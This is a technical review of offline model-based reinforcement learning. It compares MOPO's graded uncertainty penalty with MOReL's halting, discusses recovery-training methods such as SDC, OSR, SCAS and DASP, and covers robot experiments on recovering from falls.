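MOPO's error estimate has to meet a stricter requirement than MOReL's detector. MOReL discards the model's predictions in the unknown region, however wrong they are, while MOPO uses them, so u has to be large enough to cover the model's error there too. If nothing is known about a state-action pair, the only safe value of u is 1, and a single such step incurs a penalty of 198 points. That is almost as much as a halt can take from a policy that would otherwise have earned a reward of 1 at every step. In theory, the graded penalty is milder than a halt only where the model can be shown to be at least roughly right.

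In the practical version, each network in the ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by trial, mostly between 1 and 5. The bound therefore doesn't cover the policies they tested.

### The two-state example with a way back

In the earlier example, an agent earns 1 per step in a known state K and 0 in an unknown state U, and a push moves it from K to U with probability 0.05 per step. Policy A returns from U in one step, while policy B stays there. Training with halted episodes gave both policies the same score.

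Now let the rollouts continue, with a penalty of 1 per step in U and γ = 0.9 as before. Suppose the model includes the pushes and correctly predicts A's step back. For A,

$$V_A(U)=-1+0.9\,V_A(K)$$

$$V_A(K)=1+0.9\,\big[0.95\,V_A(K)+0.05\,V_A(U)\big]=\frac{0.955}{0.1045}\approx 9.14$$

so U is worth about 7.22. For B,

$$V_B(U)=\frac{-1}{1-0.9}=-10,\qquad V_B(K)=\frac{0.55}{0.145}\approx 3.79$$

A now scores clearly higher than B, so training favors A. B scores 3.79, the same as both policies scored under a halt with a penalty of 1 per step from the unknown step onward, because staying in U at −1 per step is equivalent to being in HALT. Continuing the rollout therefore changes the score only of a policy that leaves U.

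Continuing imagined episodes under a graded penalty also improves the decision in K. Bracing against the pushes is worth 9, so a policy that can return from U does slightly better without bracing, and one that can't should brace. Both choices are right in the real environment. But if the penalty in U rises above about 1.32 per step, bracing scores higher even for a policy that can return. A policy that braces never enters U, so it gets no further practice at returning. A large graded penalty can therefore lead to pure avoidance, just as a halt does.

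The first condition for learning recovery is that rollouts reach U and take at least one more step from there. If the model has no pushes, A and B both score 10, as they did under the halt. If rollouts start in K and last only one step, they can end in U, but the policy never tries an action from it.

The second condition is that the model correctly predicts which actions lead back from U. Suppose U has two actions and the model has swapped their effects. Training then reliably picks the action that keeps the agent in U, whereas a halt would have left the choice to chance. The policy's predicted return from U is 7.22, but its actual return is 0. From K, the predicted return is 9.14 and the actual return is 6.90, so the lower bound fails.

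The bound fails because the penalty is too small for an error of this size. Values in this example lie between 0 and 10, so a completely wrong prediction requires a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9 per step. With that penalty, the policy's training score from K is 5.69, below 6.90, and the policy braces. It still stores the wrong action for U but no longer goes there.

A graded penalty can also differ between actions in the same state. If the networks' predictions agree for one action and differ for another, the penalty favors the more predictable action. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) achieves a similar effect without a penalty or a halt. For each state and action, its method keeps the models that predict the lowest values and gives the most weight to the lowest of these. An action that leads back to K in every model would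 score better than one that leads back to K in only some of them.

### Has anyone tested the return?

Yu and colleagues say a potential advantage over MOReL is that a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to the confident area "without being terminated". They claim this "in principle", and their experiments don't test it.

On the D4RL benchmark, the imagined rollouts lasted one or five steps. A one-step rollout is too short to leave the region covered by the data and return, and five steps in Hopper cover only 0.04 seconds. The learner can combine values from different short rollouts into a longer plan, but only through states from which some rollout has tried an action.

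Two further tasks required the policy to go beyond the recorded behavior. In one, the recordings showed the simulated cheetah running, and the policy was now rewarded for jumping as well. In the other, they showed a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the policy was rewarded for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's average return was 4,017 in the jumping task, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode, and 2,531 in the angled run, compared with 2,312. Without the penalty, the averages fell to −981 and 19.

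These results show that a policy can benefit from going beyond the recordings, but not that it can come back, because the tasks reward staying in the new behaviour. The rollouts for these tasks also used random actions instead of the policy's own. Yu and colleagues found that this worked better, perhaps because random actions explore more unfamiliar states, and exploring those states helps with the first condition above. The benefit was limited at an angle of 60 degrees, where the average return was 841, less than half that of the best recorded episode.

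The closest evidence on whether imagined rollouts return to valid states comes from Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They set the real simulator to each imagined state and compared its next state with the model's. In Hopper, the model's error came in spikes rather than simply growing as a rollout moved away from the data, and rollouts could recover from a spike to valid states. Halting at the spike would have discarded the usable steps that followed.

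Lu and colleagues also tested how well different uncertainty measures detect the spikes. For the worst 1% of errors in Hopper and HalfCheetah, MOReL's disagreement measure ranked a spike above an ordinary step 93% of the time. But false alarms are still common because spikes are rare. The measure's average precision was 0.26, which means that, averaged over thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%. Under a graded penalty, a false alarm leads to one deduction instead of ending the rollout as a halt would.

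This is evidence about the model, though. A rollout can return to valid states after a bad prediction even if the policy hasn't learned to steer back. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often policies steered back or push the finished policies off course.

Benchmark results with tuned settings change the comparison between MOPO and MOReL. A search over penalty types, penalty sizes, rollout lengths and numbers of networks often selected much longer rollouts and larger penalties than MOPO's. On one Hopper dataset, it selected 43 steps and a λ of 39, and the score rose from 25 to 106. After tuning, MOReL's average lead in Hopper shrinks from 55 points to 18, and its lead in Walker2d disappears. The graded penalty's lead in HalfCheetah grows from 8 points to 20, mostly because of one dataset.

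Short rollouts and poor tuning explain much of MOReL's advantage in the tasks where a fall ends the episode. Its weakness in HalfCheetah remains, which is expected if halting hurts performance in tasks where a fall doesn't end the episode. But MOReL's scores come from a newer version of the datasets, and nobody tuned it with the same search.

### Values that no rollout corrects

Short rollouts also cause the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues identified. Rollouts can reach some states only on their last step, so training uses the values of those states to update others but never corrects them. If rollouts last five steps, for example, this happens to a state exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state.

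Say the last reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the value network happens to guess 500 for D when the true value is 50. The update target for the previous step is

$$1+0.99\times 500=496$$

instead of 50.5. The error then spreads backward, shrinking by only 1% per step, and the policy learns to head for D. A wrong guess that was too low would do less harm, because the policy would stay away.

Wherever a halt applies, the learner no longer depends on a guess about the next state's value. If D is in the unknown region and HALT gives a reward of −1 per step forever, D's value is fixed at −100 and the target becomes −98. This target is sound because HALT truly ends the episode. As Sims and colleagues explain, an update target is sound if the learner also trains on the next state and the policy's action there, or if the episode has truly ended.

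The repair is incomplete because a rollout can also run out of steps in a state that the detector accepts. Treating every cut-off as a termination would remove the remaining guesses, but it would train the policy as if episodes ended after five steps.

The drop in MOBILE's scores under the true dynamics, reported earlier for two datasets, comes from an experiment on nine datasets. The table gives the results for all nine, along with those of RAVL, Sims and colleagues' own method.

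| Task and source of the recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, training history | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
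| Walker2d, medium policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, training history | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

When its model was replaced with a perfect one, MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5, while RAVL averaged 96.0 with a perfect model. RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. In states whose values are never updated in training, these estimates differ, so the lowest is usually low enough to keep the policy away.

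Even with a learned model, model errors can't explain the failure. Without a penalty, the estimated values on one Walker2d dataset climbed past 10 billion. Values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the model's rewards averaged about 4, the same as the real ones.

Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work partly by accident, because they lower the values of states far from the data, which is where edge-of-reach states tend to be. The link is moderate, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. It still complicates any argument from benchmark scores, because a graded penalty may score well by lowering the false values of edge-of-reach states, whether or not the policy has learned to recover.

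Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that would fail with a perfect model, but they overlook MOReL's long rollouts. With a perfect model, the other methods could safely use long rollouts too.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, first released in December 2025, presents NEUBAY, a method that uses neither a penalty nor a halt. It limits overestimated values by making rollouts so long that the value estimated at the end has little weight. After H steps, that weight is γ^H. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250.

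Long rollouts need a model whose predictions stay plausible over many steps. NEUBAY trains 100 networks and picks one at random for each whole rollout, so the policy trains on many different but internally consistent versions of the environment. Each network uses layer normalization, which rescales its internal signals at every step and limits how far a prediction can move the state. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during a run which version it is in.

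NEUBAY truncates a rollout once the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, whereas MOReL would terminate it. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

NEUBAY averages 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. The gap is wider on a similar benchmark with narrower data (64.7 against 73.3) and on mazes (28.8 against 64.9). NEUBAY does best with recordings from poor policies, which give a pessimistic method little good behaviour to stay close to. As in most of this work, the researchers chose some settings by looking at returns in the real environment.

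In NEUBAY, lowering the threshold so that 1% of recorded pairs exceed it reduces the D4RL average from 80.1 to 45.1, and at 10% the average is 22.5, because the false values return. A strict threshold also hurt MOReL, but by making training slow or noisy.

Adding a small graded penalty to NEUBAY leaves the D4RL average at about 80, and the largest penalty tested lowers it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, however, a penalty raises the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The paper recommends bringing penalties back where safety matters most.

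None of this trains recovery from deep inside the unknown region, because the policy takes no imagined steps after the cut. Counting the next state's value removes the artificial ending, but that value is only as reliable as the training that produced it. NEUBAY's memory might help in deployment, as it did in the slot-machine test, but the benchmark scores don't isolate that effect.

### Setting the penalty on a walking robot

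*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's penalty to train ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to follow speed and direction commands. The model predicts each observation from the previous 32, and the uncertainty u is the variance among five predictions. Each policy update used 100 imagined steps, or two seconds of walking, from each of 4,096 parallel rollouts.

They trained policies with different values of λ and tested them outside the learned model. At 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in imagination but then collided with things or couldn't walk. At 2.0 or more, the robot often stood still or made only small movements. At 1.0, it walked well. The usable range is narrow: λ had to be right to within a factor of about two on either side, and Li and colleagues note that other tasks may need a different value. (The numbers don't transfer to MOPO or NEUBAY,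 which measure uncertainty in other units.)

A high λ causes the same failure as an oversized halting penalty. A graded penalty still leaves a tradeoff between exploiting the model and not moving, but the tradeoff is less abrupt because a slightly uncertain step receives only a slightly larger penalty than a familiar one.

In September 2026, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz reproduced part of this result in simulation (*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*). As λ grew, the gap between imagined and simulated returns shrank, but the imagined task reward also fell. They had to rebuild the training code, and the published model's forecasts on their own data were no better than always predicting the average.

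In their main experiment, Zymla and colleagues cut rollouts short for a different purpose. While the model itself is learning to predict many steps ahead, training stops each rollout once the ensemble becomes too uncertain, so early training isn't wasted on rollouts that have already gone wrong. This matched the accuracy of the standard method with about 72% fewer rollout steps. They found no clear difference between policies trained with the resulting model and policies trained with a model that had learned from fixed-length rollouts.

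That result suggests that a moderately better model isn't enough to change what the policy learns. It doesn't show whether halting a policy's episodes is harmful, because the policy's own rollouts were not cut in this way. Replaying the same schedule of gradually longer forecasts without checking uncertainty worked equally well, so the accuracy gain came from the schedule.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. An expert policy had collected those recordings without a fall or collision. Li and colleagues credit part of their success to this narrow data, since the penalty kept the policy in the well-behaved region where the model was accurate. The rollouts could continue into a fall, but the model's training data contained no examples of the robot falling or getting back up.

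## How does explicit recovery training work, and how does it compare with halting?

Explicit recovery training adds small random errors to recorded states and trains the policy to return from each altered state to the recorded trajectory. Unlike a halt, this trains the policy to choose some actions over others outside the data. But the training covers only states close to the recorded ones, and no study seems to have compared it with MOReL under the same disturbances.

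Recovery training deliberately puts the policy in the unknown region so that it learns to return. A graded penalty can also teach this, but only if imagined rollouts happen to enter that region. *Back to the Manifold* (2022), which adds a recovery method to robot policies trained offline, says that offline reinforcement learning otherwise has no mechanism for recovering from an unseen starting state or an outside push.

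### The shared recipe

Each recorded transition shows that some action took the agent from a state s to a next state s′. Recovery training shifts the starting point,

$$\hat s = s+\beta\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution and β sets its size. The policy then picks an action at ŝ. The training loss is small if this action leads to s′, or to the kind of state that usually follows s.

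In the earlier model of a leaning robot, the lean grows by 20% per step, minus a correction u. Suppose a recording shows a correction of 0.5 taking the lean from 1 to 0.7, and the noise shifts the starting lean to 1.1. Repeating the recorded correction would then leave the lean at 0.82, and reaching 0.7 would take a correction of 0.62. Recovery training aims to produce that larger correction. With halting, every correction at 1.1 would get the same score, because a lean of 1.1 is outside the known region.

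### SDC: matching the next state

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, or SDC, train two networks besides the policy and its value estimates. A dynamics model M predicts the next state from a state and an action. A second network, U, predicts the next state from the current state alone, so its samples show where the recordings tend to go from s. The policy solves

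$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)),\,U(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]\le\eta$$

Here D is the dataset and Q(s,a) is the estimated value of an action, which SDC learns with CQL. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two sets of samples are by comparing the similarity within each set to the similarity between them. Zhang and colleagues use four samples from each network and set the limit η to 0.05.

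The dynamics model stays fixed while the policy learns. Training calculates how a small change in the action would move the predicted next state, then adjusts the policy to bring that state closer to the target. Because the model predicts only one step, its errors can't build up as they do over a long rollout.

In a navigation task that shows the effect, an agent has to get past an obstacle to a goal on a square map whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. All the recorded runs started at heights of 0.8 or less, but the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC's policies got around the obstacle and rejoined the recorded routes. CQL and BEAR, which restrict the policy's actions but not the states it visits, did much worse because their policies followed the recorded behavior from a place where it didn't work.

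If the noise was too small, the policy never trained on unfamiliar states and failed the task. If it was too large, the target was too far from the predicted next state to be a useful guide.

### OSR: matching an action

Predicting the next state is hard when a state has many dimensions. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this in their method, OSR (out-of-sample state recovery). They train an inverse dynamics model I, which takes two successive states and estimates the action that connects them. The policy learns to copy its answer:

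$$L_{\text{OSR}}=\mathbb E_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot|\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

The state s̃ is either a recorded state or a noisy copy of one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy gives each action the same probability as the inverse model does, and it grows as the two differ more. OSR adds this loss to CQL's training.

One weakness of OSR is that each noisy state in its training examples keeps the original action as its label. In the lean example, the label for going from 1.1 to 0.7 is 0.5, although a correction of 0.5 leads to 0.82. The noisy examples therefore train the inverse model to ignore the shift instead of correcting it. The model also trains on the unaltered recordings, and if these contain a variety of corrections, it may still output a correction closer to 0.62.

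OSR's main theorem has a related limitation. It shows that OSR brings the trained policy's next states into line with the data, but it assumes that the policy that collected the data would reach nearly the same next states from ŝ as from s. Where this holds, the data-collecting policy already recovers from the shift.

Jiang, Yao and Tan tested recovery directly by interrupting trained policies with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions. The table shows scores for policies trained on the mixed medium and expert recordings, with and without the 20-step interruption.

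| Task | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 62.4 | 101.3 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 20 random steps | 42.1 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Hopper, undisturbed | 111.0 | 112.9 | 113.1 |
| Hopper, 20 random steps | 54.4 | 89.2 | 106.1 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 98.7 | 105.3 | 114.3 |
| Walker2d, 20 random steps | 52.0 | 95.6 | 110.1 |

CQL lost between a third and a half of its score, while OSR lost 3% to 6%. The Hopper comparison is especially informative because all three methods scored about the same without the interruption.

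The paper describes the random actions as noise of size 0.001. If this noise replaced the policy's own actions, the motors were almost idle for those steps, so the test was more like a brief power cut than a shove. In Hopper, 20 steps last 0.16 seconds.

A harder test started the robots in artificial states, which a generative network produced to look realistic but make the recorded policy's choice of action as uncertain as possible. OSR's policies recovered from 89% of these states in Hopper, 70% in HalfCheetah and 32% in Walker2d, compared with 39%, 34% and 13% for CQL's. CQL's successes show that policies can sometimes recover without recovery training, perhaps because behavior learned inside the border also works outside it. MOReL's policies might also recover, but the test didn't include them.

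Ordinary benchmark scores are weaker evidence about recovery. On HalfCheetah's mixed medium and expert data, CQL scored 62.4. Adding OSR's loss without noise raised the score to 92.3, and adding the noise raised it only to 94.7, so nearly all the improvement came from copying the inverse model at recorded states.

### SCAS: returning to better states

A policy trained to return to familiar states may return to a bad one, such as a fall, if the dataset contains many of them. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that nobody has shown that returning to familiar states is the best behavior, and it adds the next step's reward to SDC's objective. This is at best a partial fix, because reward over one step can favor a lunge that ends in a fall.

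SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, looks further ahead. It gives more weight to recorded next states from which the agent can expect a high return. If N(s′|s) is the distribution of next states in the data and V(s′) the estimated value of a next state, the target distribution is

$$N^*(s'|s)\;\propto\;N(s'|s)\,e^{\alpha V(s')}$$

The policy then learns to make next states from this distribution likely:

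$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim D,\ \hat s,\ s'\sim N^*(\cdot|s)}\Big[\log M\big(s'\,|\,\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose two next states are equally common after s, but one is worth 10 and the other 8. With α = 1, the better one gets about 7.4 (e²) times as much weight. With α = 0, both get equal weight, and the objective is close to SDC's but uses a different measure of distance.

This only partly solves the problem, because the target still includes only recorded next states. If every recorded continuation from s is poor, the weighting can only favor the least bad of them. The weighting also depends on accurate value estimates.

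Mao and colleagues mapped 50,000 states visited by trained policies alongside the states in the dataset. Policies trained with ordinary offline methods strayed outside the data into low-value states, while those trained with SCAS stayed near high-value recorded states. A policy could stay near the data by avoiding unfamiliar states, so the map doesn't show that SCAS teaches recovery from them.

Their test with disturbances bears more directly on recovery. They added noise of size 0.5 to the policy's actions at deployment, in tasks where actions range from −1 to 1, and SCAS held up better than the methods they compared it with. This noise acts through the simulator's physics, so the robot enters only states it can physically reach, whereas noise added directly to the state during training can produce combinations of posture and velocity that no robot would have.

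### DASP: seeking dense data

Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SDC ties the policy too closely to the recorded next states, and that OSR and SCAS depend heavily on the accuracy of their dynamics models. Their method, DASP, lets the policy return to any state where recordings are plentiful:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\hat s,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s),\ s'}\big[\log d(s')\big]$$

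where d(s′) is the density of the recordings at the next state. One compact network both predicts the next state and estimates its density. Above a chosen density, the policy gets no further credit, so it needn't head for the most common state of all. DASP still has to predict what an action does in an unfamiliar state, so it doesn't escape its own objection to dynamics models.

Across 15 locomotion datasets, DASP averaged 89.0, compared with 86.2 for a version of OSR with ten value networks and 76.3 for SCAS. In maze tasks, DASP and SCAS scored almost the same, at 68.6 and 68.5.

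Favoring dense regions of the data can also favor bad states, a problem SCAS's value weighting was meant to address. If a recorded robot spent much of its time lying on the floor, those states are dense in the data. DASP relies on its ordinary value estimates to steer the policy away from them.

### What the benchmark scores can and can't settle

On 12 locomotion datasets, Mao and colleagues report total scores of 810.1 for SCAS, 714.6 for SDC, 606.7 for OSR and 593.3 for MOPO. These totals suggest that explicit recovery training can do better than MOPO's graded penalty, but they can't establish a ranking. The scores in OSR's own paper add up to 830.1 on the same 12 datasets, and the 223-point gap between the two OSR totals is larger than SCAS's lead over MOPO.

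MOReL is missing from that comparison. The next table totals MOReL's published scores, the scores from the SDC and OSR papers, and SCAS's scores as Jiang, Jiang and Tan list them.

| Datasets | MOReL | SDC | OSR | SCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 datasets | 351.3 | 263.0 | 303.2 | 345.2 |
| Walker2d, 4 datasets | 260.5 | 231.0 | 301.4 | 270.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 datasets | 161.2 | 231.9 | 225.5 | 194.5 |
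| All 12 | 773.0 | 725.9 | 830.1 | 809.9 |

MOReL has the highest total in Hopper and the lowest in HalfCheetah, as in the earlier comparison with MOPO. Its low total in HalfCheetah isn't necessarily caused by a lack of recovery training, since CQL has none either and still totals 188.4 there. The papers also differ in their tuning and may have used different versions of the datasets.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the recordings. On the three datasets from random policies, MOReL totals 116.5, compared with 61.1 for SDC, 59.0 for OSR and 45.0 for SCAS. On the other nine datasets, it trails all three methods. Random recordings contain few states worth returning to, but MOReL can still combine their scattered transitions into better behavior by planning in its model.

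None of these scores comes from a test with a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues describe MOReL as related work but leave it out of their experiments. Jiang, Yao and Tan's interruption tests covered CQL, SDC and OSR, and a further comparison added RORL, which smooths the policy and its value estimates around recorded states. No one has tested whether MOReL would lose more than OSR after the same interruption.

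### Halting and recovery training side by side

The two approaches differ most in what they teach about states outside the data.

| | Halting in MOReL | Explicit recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| States used to train the policy | States that imagined rollouts reach before they halt | Recorded states and noisy copies of them |
| Signal outside the data | The same penalty for every action | A better score for actions that lead back |
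| What the model must get right | Next states in the known region, and where that region ends | The effect of an action just outside the data, or the action that leads back |
| Distance from the data | The penalty applies at any distance | The signal covers only the range of the noise |
| After entry in deployment | No trained response where every action was unknown | A trained return nearby, and no trained response further out |

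Halting has an advantage before the agent leaves the data. The halt penalty propagates back through the value estimates, so an action can get a low value because it makes a halt likely ten steps later. The recovery losses cover only the next step. Because SDC and OSR also apply at or near recorded states, they do discourage actions that leave the data immediately, but they don't account for the risk that the agent is pushed off the data later.

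In the example with states K and U, bracing against pushes helped only an agent that couldn't return from U. A recovery loss may teach such an agent to return. But if a push moves the agent beyond the range of the training noise, it still can't return, and the recovery loss doesn't teach it to brace. Halting makes the agent brace whether or not it can return, provided the model includes the pushes.

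Halting also has a stronger guarantee, because Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on return. OSR's theorem concerns the state reached at the next step and gives no such bound.

### How far the training reaches

OSR used noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in Hopper, about the same as the benchmark's normal variation in starting states. If the noise is in the state's own units, as the formula implies, a lean 0.05 radians (3 degrees) beyond the nearest recorded posture is ten standard deviations away. The policy would almost never train on such a lean, although a Hopper can lean 0.2 radians before its episode ends.

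Increasing the noise in OSR can make it perform worse. On Hopper's mixed medium and expert data, raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score from 112.9 to 17.1. In HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the score from 94.6 to 82.3, so the usable range depends on the robot.

Independent noise is also a poor imitation of a push because it changes each joint and velocity separately, while a real push moves the whole body in one direction. Millions of noisy training states can include hardly any that resemble a hard shove from the side.

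Looking only one step ahead limits recovery too. If a robot has to crouch or step sideways before it can regain its gait, the best first move may take it further from the recordings, and a one-step loss would penalize that. Long rollouts under a graded penalty could in principle teach the robot that move, if the model were accurate that far ahead.

Jiang, Yao and Tan concede that neither SDC nor OSR can bring a robot back from far outside the data, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to work out how. In their example, a Walker2d robot didn't recover after 100 steps of random actions.

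*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) reaches farther from the data by running a model backward. Given a recorded state and an action, its reverse model estimates the state that came before. Repeating this with actions that keep a consistent direction produces a path away from the data. Followed forward, the same path leads back, and a policy can learn from it. The paper uses these paths to find a familiar reference point for each unfamiliar state, but they could also be used to train a robot to get up or regain its balance. However, the reverse model also has to extrapolate, and if it predicts wrongly, the policy learns from a path back that doesn't exist.

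### Can the two be combined?

In principle, halting and recovery training fit together well, because each applies where the other has little to offer. A combined objective could be

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\hat M_p)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat s}\big[L_{\text{rec}}(\hat s)\big]$$

where the first term is the return in the pessimistic MDP and L_rec is a recovery loss such as SDC's. The loss would apply only at noisy states where every action is unknown.

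There, the recovery loss would select among policies that halting does not distinguish, with little or no reduction in training return. MOReL's lower bound would still hold.

The combination would also limit the harm if the model wrongly predicted an easy return. HALT would still fix the value of entering the unknown region, so the false prediction couldn't lead the policy to enter it, as it can under a graded penalty. But the policy could still learn the wrong action for a robot that got there by accident.

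In practice, the two terms would share one network, so training at noisy states could change the policy's actions at known ones. The noise would also have to be large enough to move states across the border but small enough for the model to still be useful there. The detector by definition rejects the model's predictions beyond that border, so the recovery loss would need a second, looser threshold.

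No published method seems to combine a true halt with a recovery loss. The pessimistic method of Li and colleagues has neither. It lowers value estimates most where the models disagree and the estimates are high. One could add SDC's loss to it, since both methods build on CQL.

Another option is to correct the action during deployment. *CDSA* (2024) estimates the direction in which the recordings become denser, uses an inverse dynamics model to find an action that moves the state that way, and adds it to the policy's own action. This would leave the weights of a policy trained with a halt unchanged, so it couldn't disturb what the policy learned in the known region. However, it would still need an inverse model that works outside the data, and the added action could interfere with a good gait unless it stayed small in familiar states.

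## What do robots learn when falling no longer ends the episode?

Robots can learn to get up and carry on with a task if training continues after a fall. But this isn't always enough, and many of the successful systems also start some episodes from fallen poses or add rewards that favor standing up.

The best evidence comes from humanoid robots trained in a physics simulator, which still predicts the next state well when the robot is on the floor. MOReL's learned model, by contrast, has no basis for predictions outside its recorded data. The robots' episodes also end because the robot has failed, whereas MOReL's end because the model might be wrong. The robot experiments therefore show how ending an episode early affects learning when the model can be trusted.

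### The case for ending at a fall

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy short recordings of human motion, such as walks and backflips. An episode ended when the character's torso or head touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time. Rewards were never negative, so falling could never earn more than staying up.

Peng and colleagues' main argument is that if a fall doesn't end the episode, early training data will consist mostly of futile struggling, and the network will spend much of its capacity on it. An untrained character falls almost at once and can't get up. If it falls one second into a 20-second episode, it spends 95% of that episode on the floor.

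Peng and colleagues trained policies with and without ending the episode early when the character fell, then tested them all with early endings turned off. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible return, the backflip policy scored 0.791 when trained with early endings and 0.379 when trained without them. The sideflip policy scored 0.823 and 0.355, while walking hardly changed (0.980 and 0.974). A character trained without early endings could end up lying on the ground and miming the motion, which still earns part of the reward. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues saw the same behavior in other runs.

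The policies learned to keep their balance even though episodes ended at a fall. The running policy withstood a forward push of 720 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a free 45 kg body by 3.2 meters per second. Training included no pushes, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to recover from the random variation in its own actions during training. The policy can learn to correct a stumble because the episode is still running, which resembles turning back at the border of the data.

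Separate policies, trained on recordings of people getting up, handled recovery from falls. When a character fell, a selector compared the policies' value estimates and switched to one of these recovery policies. *Fingers as Legs* (Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann, 2026) also uses separate policies for crawling and recovery, in a robotic hand that walks on its fingertips. Episodes for the crawling policy end when the palm touches the ground or tilts too far. The recovery policy starts with the hand on its side, and its episodes do not end early. It righted the hand in 28 of 32 simulated falls.

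Some designers deliberately end episodes to teach a policy what to avoid. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends if the foot on the board slides more than 5 cm from where it started. This pushes the policy to plant that foot before collecting reward for moving the board.

### Ending the episode by chance

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, tested a compromise on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The policy earns reward for following a recorded human motion. Many systems would end the episode once the robot's body was more than 0.25 m too high or too low, or turned more than 90 degrees from the recording. In *Stubborn*, the episode instead ends with probability 0.005 at each step until the robot is back within these limits.

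A robot that stays outside gets 200 steps on average. At 50 steps per second, that is four seconds, the time Yang and colleagues allow for getting up. The reward has no special term for recovery.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a fallen robot earns nothing on the floor, needs 100 steps to stand, and then earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and no further reward if the episode ends, getting up is worth

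$$0.995^{100}\times 0.99^{100}\times 100\approx 22.2$$

and staying down is worth 0. If the episode ended at the fall, the policy would never act on the floor, so training couldn't compare the two.

To test recovery, Yang and colleagues gave the robot pushes of 5 meters per second during one dance, with ten pushes from each of four directions. The robot had 1,000 steps to get its body back to within a set distance of the recorded motion. They also trained a policy with a fixed window, which ends the episode only after the robot has been outside the limits for 200 consecutive steps.

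| Training | Recovered to within 0.15 m | Recovered to within 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Without the random ending | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Random ending, 0.005 per step | 90.0% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The paper never defines the policy in the first row. Yang and colleagues present their mechanism as a replacement for "hard termination", so this policy probably trained with episodes that ended at the first violation. But they describe both this policy and a separate test, in which violations never end an episode, as removing probabilistic termination. If the first row used the same setup as that test, the comparison would not be evidence against ending episodes at the first violation.

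On the likelier reading, the gain from continuing is large. At the stricter distance, the policy trained with random endings recovered from 36 of 40 pushes, while the policy trained without them recovered from 22. That gap is too wide to be explained by chance differences in the pushes. The fixed window's 39 successes are too close to 36 to establish which method is better. The figures come from one saved version of each policy on one motion, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues compared the policies at the same training iteration but did not confirm that each had the same amount of simulated experience.

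The first policy still recovered 22 times. The limits are loose enough for a robot to stagger a good deal without breaking them, so even a policy whose episodes end at the limits can practice regaining its balance. Some of that skill may also carry over to states beyond the limits.

### What the extra time costs

The fixed window had the best recovery rate at the stricter distance, but its policy sometimes avoided the hard parts of the motion. The robot stood still while the recording moved past a difficult passage, or skipped the passage and rejoined the motion afterwards. The policy's successful recoveries at the stricter distance took 473 steps on average, or about nine and a half seconds.

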